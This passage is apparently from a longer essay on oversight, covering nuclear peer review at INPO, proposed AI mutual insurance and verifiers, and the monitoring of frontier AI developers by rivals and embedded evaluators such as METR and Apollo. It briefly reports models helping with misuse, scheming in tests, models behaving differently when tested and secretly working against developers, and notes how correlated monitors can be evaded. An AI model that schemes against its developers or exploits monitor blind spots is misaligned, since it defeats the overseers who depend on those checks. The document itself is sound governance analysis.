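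I think Bunn's reply is right as far as it goes, and it changes the lesson. An extra guard who can open the vault alone creates another way in, but requiring that guard's agreement to open it makes theft harder. Likewise, it is much safer to let a second overseer block an action than to let it take the action alone. Neither side had much data, however. At a panel published by CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan called the exchange theoretical and said that good empirical work on insider threats had been lacking.

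### Safeguards of different kinds

The pilot in Landau's story had other ways of steering, rather than a second rudder of the same design, which might have failed for the same reason as the first. Jenna Bednar, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, develops a similar idea about governments in *The Robust Federation* (2009).

Every government in a federation is tempted to cheat. The national government may take over powers that belong to the states, while a state may neglect its duties or shift its burdens to its neighbours. Bednar describes several safeguards against this. The governments can retaliate against one another. National institutions can make encroachment difficult, for instance by giving the states a say in national law. Voters can punish politicians who overstep. Political parties can tie national and state politicians together, so that each depends on the other's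 success. Courts can rule on who has broken the agreement.

None of these safeguards is enough alone. Retaliation can be so destructive that a threat to use it over a minor breach is hard to believe. Voters may be happy with a breach that benefits them. Courts make mistakes and depend on others to enforce their rulings. But the safeguards have different weaknesses, so one can cover breaches that another misses. A court or an election can deal with a modest breach with limited harm, and the threat of retaliation discourages a government from going much further.

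This resembles the graduated sanctions of the Spanish irrigators, except that different bodies hold different penalties. An offender who captures the court escapes one penalty but still faces the rest. As with the irrigators' fines, though, the milder penalties need a serious final sanction behind them.

Bednar uses game theory and historical examples to explain how imperfect safeguards could hold a federation together, but does not measure how often they do. This arrangement also lacks some of the simple backup shown in the table. If only the court can detect a certain kind of breach, the four other safeguards do not help when the court misses it. A system needs different kinds of safeguard and, for the most dangerous breaches, more than one that can respond.

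### A test of independence

Separate names, offices and staff do not make monitors independent. Four questions help to find out whether they are:

1. Do they share a source of information? If several inspectors all read records that the inspected party writes, one false record can deceive them all. Assessors who rely on data chosen by the company they assess are in this position.
2. Do they share a funder? A funder can weaken several bodies at once by withdrawing its money, or change what they do by attaching conditions to it. In 1970, the only grant that Phoenix and East Chicago Heights could get from the main federal programme for police was for studying how to merge their forces with their neighbours'.
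3. Do they share a legal basis? If one statute gives all of them their powers, a single repeal or court ruling can take those powers away.
4. Do they share a technology? Monitors that use the same software or the same method will tend to miss the same things.

The last of these can do a lot of damage even if nothing disables all the monitors at once. Suppose that half of all violations are easy to detect and half are hard, and that each of five monitors catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each monitor catches half of all violations. Together, the five catch nearly all of the easy ones but only 41 per cent of the hard ones, or about 70 per cent overall. They would catch 97 per cent if each had an even chance of catching every violation. Violators who know which kind is hard to detect will choose it, which lowers the overall rate further.

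Monitors can still be useful if the answer to one of the questions is "yes". Bodies in a polycentric system have to share some rules, and separate sources of information can be expensive. How likely the shared thing is to fail matters more, and whether the actor being watched controls it matters most. If that actor can cut off the monitors' information, money, powers or tools in one move, the monitors should count as one for that purpose, just as offices that answer to one party boss count as one centre.

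The answers can also be wrong, because some dependencies are hard to see from outside. A direct check is to stage harmless violations without warning the monitors and record which monitors notice. If five monitors each catch half the violations and their failures are independent, all five should miss the same violation about 3 per cent of the time. If all five miss it in 20 or 30 per cent of the trials, they share a weakness, even if nobody has identified it yet.

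## Mutual insurance and peer review, from nuclear power to AI

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since 1979. They also jointly own an insurer, so each helps pay when another has an accident. Several writers on AI want frontier developers to copy one or both arrangements, which would give rival companies a reason to watch one another and a way to do it.

### After Three Mile Island

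In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission, whose work helped persuade the electricity companies to police themselves. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body in Atlanta. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), they did so because they recognized that what any one company does affects them all. A second accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant in the country.

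In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees traces the industry's reform to this predicament. He calls the result communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards, and judges it a surprising success.

An INPO inspection goes roughly like this:

1. INPO and the companies write the standards together. They set them higher than the law requires.
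2. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some work for INPO and others are reactor operators and engineers on loan from other companies, which lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.
3. The team examines operations, maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection. It watches the operators work in a simulator, and asks whether managers really put safety first.
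4. At a closing meeting, the team tells the company's chief executive what it found, including hunches that it can't yet prove. INPO also gives the plant a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin), which it shares privately with the chief executive.
5. The company commits itself to specific repairs, and the next team checks whether they worked.
6. If the company doesn't respond, INPO's head takes the matter to its chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last resort is to suspend the company's membership.

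INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but the threat of suspension is serious because of the insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the ratings agency AM Best as saying that NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities. INPO lets NEIL read its inspection reports, and NEIL looks for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* adds that a plant's rating helps determine its premium.

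Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. A company suspended by INPO would have trouble getting this insurance from NEIL and would find hardly any other insurers. The final sanction therefore requires three bodies: INPO can suspend a company, NEIL can refuse to insure it, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can stop it from operating without insurance.

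Plant performance improved under this system. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. INPO credits the industry's effort to go beyond the regulations, but the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the NRC. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no plants without peer review to compare.

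### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of the system was at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described its history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds clear evidence of decline and tells the chief executive | |
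| December 1985 | Rates the plant 5, the lowest category | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management's "defensive attitude" |
| October 1986 | Inspects again and raises the rating to 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Rates the plant 5 again | Rejects the company's claim that the fault lay mainly with the plant |
| January 1988 | Writes to the board committee | |

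INPO identified the problems early, but the plant kept running for 27 months after INPO's first warning. Inspectors returned, Pate met the chief executive privately, and the company announced a series of improvement programmes. At a meeting in October 1987, when the plant was already shut, the chief executive asked in effect why INPO was bringing him these problems when he had just reorganised.

INPO also missed the plant's worst problems. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the NRC acted after it received information that operators had slept on duty and left the control room unattended. The company's own inquiry later heard that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown. Some had played video games, and one witness described an occasion when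 everyone in the control room was asleep. Yet INPO had raised the plant's rating in the autumn before the shutdown. It had noticed that managers were supervising the operators poorly, but a visiting team of 15 to 20 people is unlikely to see operators asleep. When INPO later asked to see the evidence from the inquiry, the company refused until Pate insisted.

The shutdown alone did not change the company's leadership. INPO told the board committee that the trouble originated at headquarters, which the company's managers had repeatedly denied. INPO then asked that its letter be made public, although it normally keeps its findings private. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, five days after forwarding the letter. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, connects his departure to INPO's criticism that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

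At Philadelphia Electric, the NRC stopped the reactors and INPO appealed to the managers' superiors, but neither did both. World Nuclear News reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies, without an NRC order, to shut plants or delay opening them until they fixed particular problems. Those companies agreed to act, whereas Philadelphia Electric agreed to little. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO's work a complement to government and not a substitute for it.

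A regulator can also rely too heavily on peer review. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If INPO relies on the NRC to be tough and the NRC relies on INPO to be thorough, each may do less than it would alone. In 2002, more than twenty years after its inspections began, INPO had to warn every plant about damage to the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which it blamed on a weak safety culture.

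### A mutual for frontier developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a similar body for AI. They argue that ordinary lawsuits won't control the risks because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without any expert investigation of what went wrong. Under their plan, frontier developers would fund a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pay for shared safety research.

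*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out a model for a mutual whose members would be a few major AI developers. They would pool the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and each would bear its own routine risks or insure them elsewhere. If the mutual followed the nuclear pattern, engineers from the other members would investigate a serious incident, because their companies would share the cost of the next one. If a member ignored their findings, the mutual would raise its premium, then appeal to the member's board, and finally cancel its cover.

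All three authors have a commercial interest in the idea. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells audits and insurance for AI systems, and Trout is a research fellow there. Trout says that he finished the research for the 2025 article before joining and that the company did not fund it. A biographical note to Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* also lists Dattani as a board member of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Kvist as a former product lead at Anthropic. An insurer, an evaluator and a developer that share people are less independent of one another than they appear, though none of this makes the authors' argument wrong.

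Mutual insurance is much older than nuclear power. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city was full of closely packed wooden houses, and the mutual encouraged people to build in brick. Shipowners have run mutuals for about 170 years, and these now cover over 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. These schemes had many members, though, and a burnt house or a lost ship is easy to see and fairly easy to value.

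Nuclear operators are closer to AI developers in number (INPO had 27 member companies in 2007), but they have less to hide from one another. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and only some of them compete with one another. Frontier developers all compete, and an engineer inspecting a rival's unreleased model would learn what the rival most wants to keep secret.

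### When insurance makes people more careful

Insurance can undermine safety because people who don't pay for their own accidents have less reason to avoid them, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard.

His answer starts with why companies are already careless. A company may be "judgment-proof", meaning that it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause and so ignores the part it couldn't pay. It may be racing its competitors, expect a government bailout, or have overconfident founders. It may also leave safety research to others, since everyone can use the results. Insurance can improve matters only where companies are careless for reasons like these.

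Whether it does so depends on the insurer's efforts. Insurers can charge careless clients more, make clients pay part of each loss, inspect them, require particular precautions, and refuse to pay when clients break the terms. They can also fund research and lobby for stricter laws. If these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect".

The same insurer can produce both outcomes. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $150 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 3 to 2 per cent. It would prevent an average of $200 million of harm a year, so it is worth taking. The developer has assets of $10 billion and could join four others in a mutual where all five share every loss equally.

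| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer each year | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| It could pay for the whole accident | $200 million | Yes |
| It can lose only its own $10 billion | $100 million | No |
| It joins the mutual, which charges everyone the same | $40 million | No |
| It joins the mutual, which charges $160 million more for omitting the precaution | $200 million | Yes |

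In the third row, the mutual makes the developer more careless than it was without insurance. The surcharge in the last row reverses this, but only if the mutual can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, which is why NEIL needs INPO's reports. The other four members together save $160 million a year if the developer takes the precaution seriously, so they have reason to pay for inspections. But each would prefer that the others pay. This is second-order free-riding again, and compulsory dues solve it, as the punishment fund did.

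Trout finds the greatest potential in catastrophes that hurt outsiders. When a product injures its buyers, the market already punishes the maker to some extent, because customers go elsewhere. But a company attacked with the help of a model it never used has no business to take away from the developer. He also points to the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to every developer's reputation.

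He doubts that a suitable insurer will appear on its own, so he wants the law to require insurance against catastrophic risks but not routine ones. The requirement should also encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, which a monopoly would not need to do. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, had already taken the legal rules for such a scheme from nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a limit, and would have to insure that liability.

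Trout would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. A captive gives no outsider a reason to check the company, because the owner pays premiums to itself and can overrule its own inspectors. Letting AI developers satisfy the law this way would decentralise oversight but leave each developer in control of its own. Captives can still be a sensible way to set money aside, and Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, reports that AI data centres are increasing demand for them to cover physical risks.

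The single insurer would itself need oversight. If developers need cover to operate and only one body sells it, that body can close any of them down. The established companies would own it, and they might set a premium that no newcomer could pay or agree on standards lax enough to suit them all. INPO has outside advisers, but in 2007 its board consisted entirely of executives from member companies. It uses a separate board to accredit training programmes, and at most two of that board's five sitting members may come from utilities. An AI mutual would need at least that much separation from its members, as well as courts and regulators able to overturn its decisions.

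### Hiring one's own referee

A rival group of proposals would use private inspectors without making them insurers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets". The government would set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a related system of "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. The inspectors in these schemes are usually called independent verification organisations.

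The case for private inspectors is that officials know less about frontier AI than the companies do and rules written in advance soon go out of date, while private inspectors can hire specialists and revise their methods quickly. Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers.

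Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier, so a strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to whichever agency would approve them. The incentive is worse if a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits, as it would have under a failed California bill, because the developer needs only to do whatever earns the certificate.

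Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that officials would have to know enough to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgements and be independent enough to resist the developers. If the government could do that, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil says it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers, its later customers, wanted strict tests because buyers worried about their own safety. Since much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who aren't the developers' customers, he would require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers do the verifying. The government would set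 the minimum coverage and make sure the insurers could pay.

The arrangements differ mainly in who suffers when an inspector is too kind.

| Inspector | Who chooses it | Who pays if it is too lenient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The developer | Mostly the victims, though the verifier may lose its licence | Leniency attracts customers |
| Commercial insurer | The developer | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | Low prices attract customers |
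| Single mutual | Nobody, if the law requires membership | The other developers | Members may protect one another |
| Pure captive | The developer | The developer itself | No outsider has any money at stake |

The companies that INPO inspects also pay its inspectors, but Weil's objection seems to apply less here because an American nuclear operator can't switch to another institute, and the companies that set the standards would suffer from an accident at a badly run plant. Letting companies choose a lenient inspector seems more dangerous than having them pay for inspections.

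### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers already cover some AI risks, mostly the smaller ones that businesses face when they use AI. Weil notes that the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for chatbot errors. Some cyber policies now cover security failures that AI causes and fraud that uses faked voices or video. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's policies could cover a sales agent that leaks customers' personal details or an assistant that invents a company policy. AI systems that pass AIUC's audit can get better terms. Big technology companies also offer some protection themselves. After Microsoft promised in 2023 to cover its customers against copyright claims over its AI tools, others including OpenAI and Adobe followed within months.

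Other insurers are pulling back. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that start-ups are trying to fill the gaps. The US insurance industry added optional exclusions for generative AI to its standard liability wording in January 2026. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, thinks the retreat is serious enough to need government intervention. He mainly wants insurance to speed up the use of AI rather than restrain the companies that build it.

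Insurers worry most about a single fault that affects many clients. *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but could not price the failure of a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because most clients have no accident in a given year and their premiums pay for those who do. A common-cause failure removes that protection because many clients have losses at the same time.

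Insurers also offer little coverage for frontier AI because developers have little reason to buy it. A company does not need insurance against damages so large that it would go bankrupt before paying them. New laws do not always add to its liability, either. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's 2025 law on frontier AI caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

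### Few members and enormous losses

Compulsory insurance would create demand, but the mutual would still have to set a price. Suppose five developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe. A clean record over those 25 company-years would occur about one time in 20 even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each company were 11 per cent, and would also be unsurprising if the chance were 0.1 per cent. For a $20 billion loss, each company's fair premium could therefore be $20 million or $2.2 billion a year, and past claims would hardly help the mutual decide.

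Weil replies that insurers have often started without past claims. They covered satellite launches before there was a history of satellite losses, and nuclear power stations that had never had a meltdown. For AI, they can look at how much computing power a developer uses, how its models perform in safety tests and how widely it releases them, then charge extra for whatever remains unclear. A developer could lower its premium by letting the insurer see more. Policies would last a year, and a major new training run would trigger a new assessment. In a 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Daniel Carpenter suggests learning from how insurers have priced terrorism, another severe risk with few past claims, since the attacks of 2001.

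This is a reasonable way to find a price, but it doesn't provide the money to pay for an accident. If the true yearly chance is 1 per cent for each of the five, fair premiums bring in a total of $1 billion a year, and it takes 20 years to save enough for a single $20 billion loss. Until then, the members would have to promise further payments after an accident. Similarly, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents, a serious accident at one reactor can lead to the operators of all the others being charged a share of the cost.

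In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes a similar rule for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. This would give them a reason to monitor one another even if they never formed a mutual. Weil also supports the idea, because it makes more money available and gives each company a stake in its rivals' precautions.

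Some losses would be too large for a mutual even then. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost at least as much. Five developers paying $1 trillion each would cover less than a third of that. They probably couldn't pay that much, since a catastrophe that turned the public against AI would reduce the value of every member just when the mutual needed them to pay. A mutual is more exposed to this risk than an ordinary insurer, which also collects premiums from other industries.

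Money from outside the industry would help. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising it through catastrophe bonds. Investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. They would demand more interest from a developer that looked dangerous. The government could share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, but a developer that expects the government to pay has less reason to be careful.

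Weil accepts that insurers would have little reason to study the most extreme risks, because they would go bankrupt before paying for them. He would require insurers to publish their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of these risks. He also wants courts to award extra damages after a near miss, because after a catastrophe the developer or the court might no longer exist. He hopes that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, will also prevent many extreme losses.

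### The loss that nobody insures

Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder meant to cause. Otherwise, people could burn down a rival's warehouse and have their insurer pay for the damage. An insider power grab is deliberate, so a standard policy would not cover one carried out by the company's own leaders. The insurer would then lack the financial incentive to prevent it that Trout and Weil both rely on.

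The gap is narrower for junior staff. An employer can often insure itself against an employee's misconduct if its managers neither ordered it nor knew about it. A mutual could therefore charge a developer more if a single engineer could copy a model or redirect thousands of AI agents without a second person's approval. But the law usually treats a chief executive's knowledge and intent as the company's own.

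Lawmakers could require the mutual to pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from those responsible, as some compulsory motor insurance does when a driver runs somebody over on purpose. This would restore the other developers' financial reason to look for signs of a plot. It would do little to deter the plotters, who would face worse consequences than a higher premium if they failed and might control the courts that enforce repayment if they succeeded.

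Against this danger, then, a mutual is useful for the access it gains to the companies it insures. A policy could require records that executives cannot erase, two people's consent for the most dangerous uses of a model, and visits from inspectors the company did not choose. Inspectors could take a refusal straight to the board, as Pate did at Philadelphia Electric. But a chief executive who controlled the board could ignore the inspectors, and might accept the loss of cover too, unless someone outside the company was willing and able to stop it from running its models uninsured.

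## Rival developers, outside assessors, staff and campaigners as monitors

Several groups already monitor frontier developers, though a mutual insurer that inspects them is still a proposal. Rivals have tested one another's models, and outside evaluators have begun working as embedded assessors at two developers. Employees take their worries to managers, officials and reporters, and outside groups publish scores.

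| Monitor | What it can see | Who can dismiss it | What follows from a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Released models, through the interface that customers use | Either company, by declining to take part again | Bad publicity |
| Embedded assessor | Internal records, models and staff, as far as the developer agrees | The developer, by ending the agreement | Bad publicity, possibly with the evidence removed |
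| Employee | Whatever the job involves | The developer | An internal inquiry, an official investigation or nothing |
| Outside scorer | Released models and published documents | Nobody | Bad publicity |

The monitors with the best view are the ones the developer can dismiss.

### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and in August they published the results together. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. They wanted to know what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt in difficult situations, and did not try to estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

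OpenAI's tests favoured neither company:

- The Claude models were best at keeping to an operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it.
- OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- On questions that tempt a model to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent. o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more.
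- In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

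A rival is useful as a monitor because it brings different tests. OpenAI acknowledged that some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, went beyond what it usually examined. But a rival's tests can also mislead. One of OpenAI's tests used prompts from testers who had been trying to make OpenAI's own models fail, so Claude's high score may partly reflect that the prompts weren't designed to make Claude fail. In another, Claude looked weaker than o3 until OpenAI corrected the automatic grader's mistakes.

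The exercise was also a fairly gentle form of monitoring. Neither company saw how the other trained its models or used them internally. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the faults Anthropic found were in models that OpenAI had already begun to replace. OpenAI said it was working on most of those faults. Neither company could make the other fix anything, and companies that grade each other may find it convenient to be lenient.

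OpenAI wrote of future rounds, but the companies do not appear to have published one. In early 2026, an outside non-profit evaluator, METR, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. This was much more access than the rivals had given each other, perhaps because METR doesn't sell a competing model.

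### A limit that is easy to measure and easy to dodge

Rivals can also watch one another by agreeing on a limit and publishing figures that show they are keeping to it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

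Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would be a minimum that no developer could go below without showing its safeguards.

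Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can become much better at writing software this way without getting better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more powerful.

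Elinor Ostrom thought rules should be easy to check, and a perplexity limit would be, at least if everyone uses the same text. But Kaplan's objection is serious, because a rule can be easy to check and still not restrain anyone. The equivalent of the Japanese villages' ban on indoor wells would be to limit, or at least disclose, reinforcement learning as well.

In other respects the exchange was encouraging. OpenAI had already released perplexity data for its models, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called an excellent sign. Once Anthropic did the same, each company had some of the information it would need to keep a rule on condition that the other did too. But each had measured its own models, and a developer with something to hide could leave out its strongest one. Under a binding limit, someone else would have to measure the models and decide whether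 the safeguards were adequate.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators mostly used to test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's example is a 2026 hack involving OpenAI at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do embedded work itself, but the argument is a good one.

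In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. He said the team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how Anthropic trained its models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started.

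EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

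Competition helped spread the practice. Altman responded to Amodei by promising that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
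| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a further test of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| Transluce | Alignment and safeguards | An agreed scope |

All four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the assessors get access to selected materials instead of roughly the freedom of an employee. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. According to a report he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

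Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. What staff say in conversation is harder to publish. If an engineer tells Apollo about a failure, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

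This gives OpenAI a reason to confirm true findings, because a refusal would look bad. But it also lets the company learn which claims its staff have made, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who made them. An engineer who foresees this may say nothing. Assessors would probably hear more if they could take such reports to an outside body that could question the company without naming the engineer.

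### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's work at Anthropic soon led to a disagreement over how to describe AI's effect on the company's research speed. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR could read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

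Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but disputes the report's account of how fast progress was moving. METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

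The same day, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

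Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a rate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

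Outsiders would have struggled to reach this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that a single model had jumped ahead and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. That argument is much harder to make given the results from unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which suggests that the access changed the assessors' minds.

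According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but it wrote that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

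Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, and it would be bad if safety reports taught rivals how to speed up. But the company still decides which evidence about itself the public may see. Because METR has the right to state its conclusion, Anthropic cannot turn a bad verdict into a good one, but Anthropic can prevent other experts from checking whether METR made a mistake.

It would help if an insurer, a government agency or another evaluator also read METR's full report, as NEIL reads INPO's private inspection reports. That reader could then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the verdict. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea. A subpoena would get round the company's control over the evidence, though members of Congress might leak what they learned.

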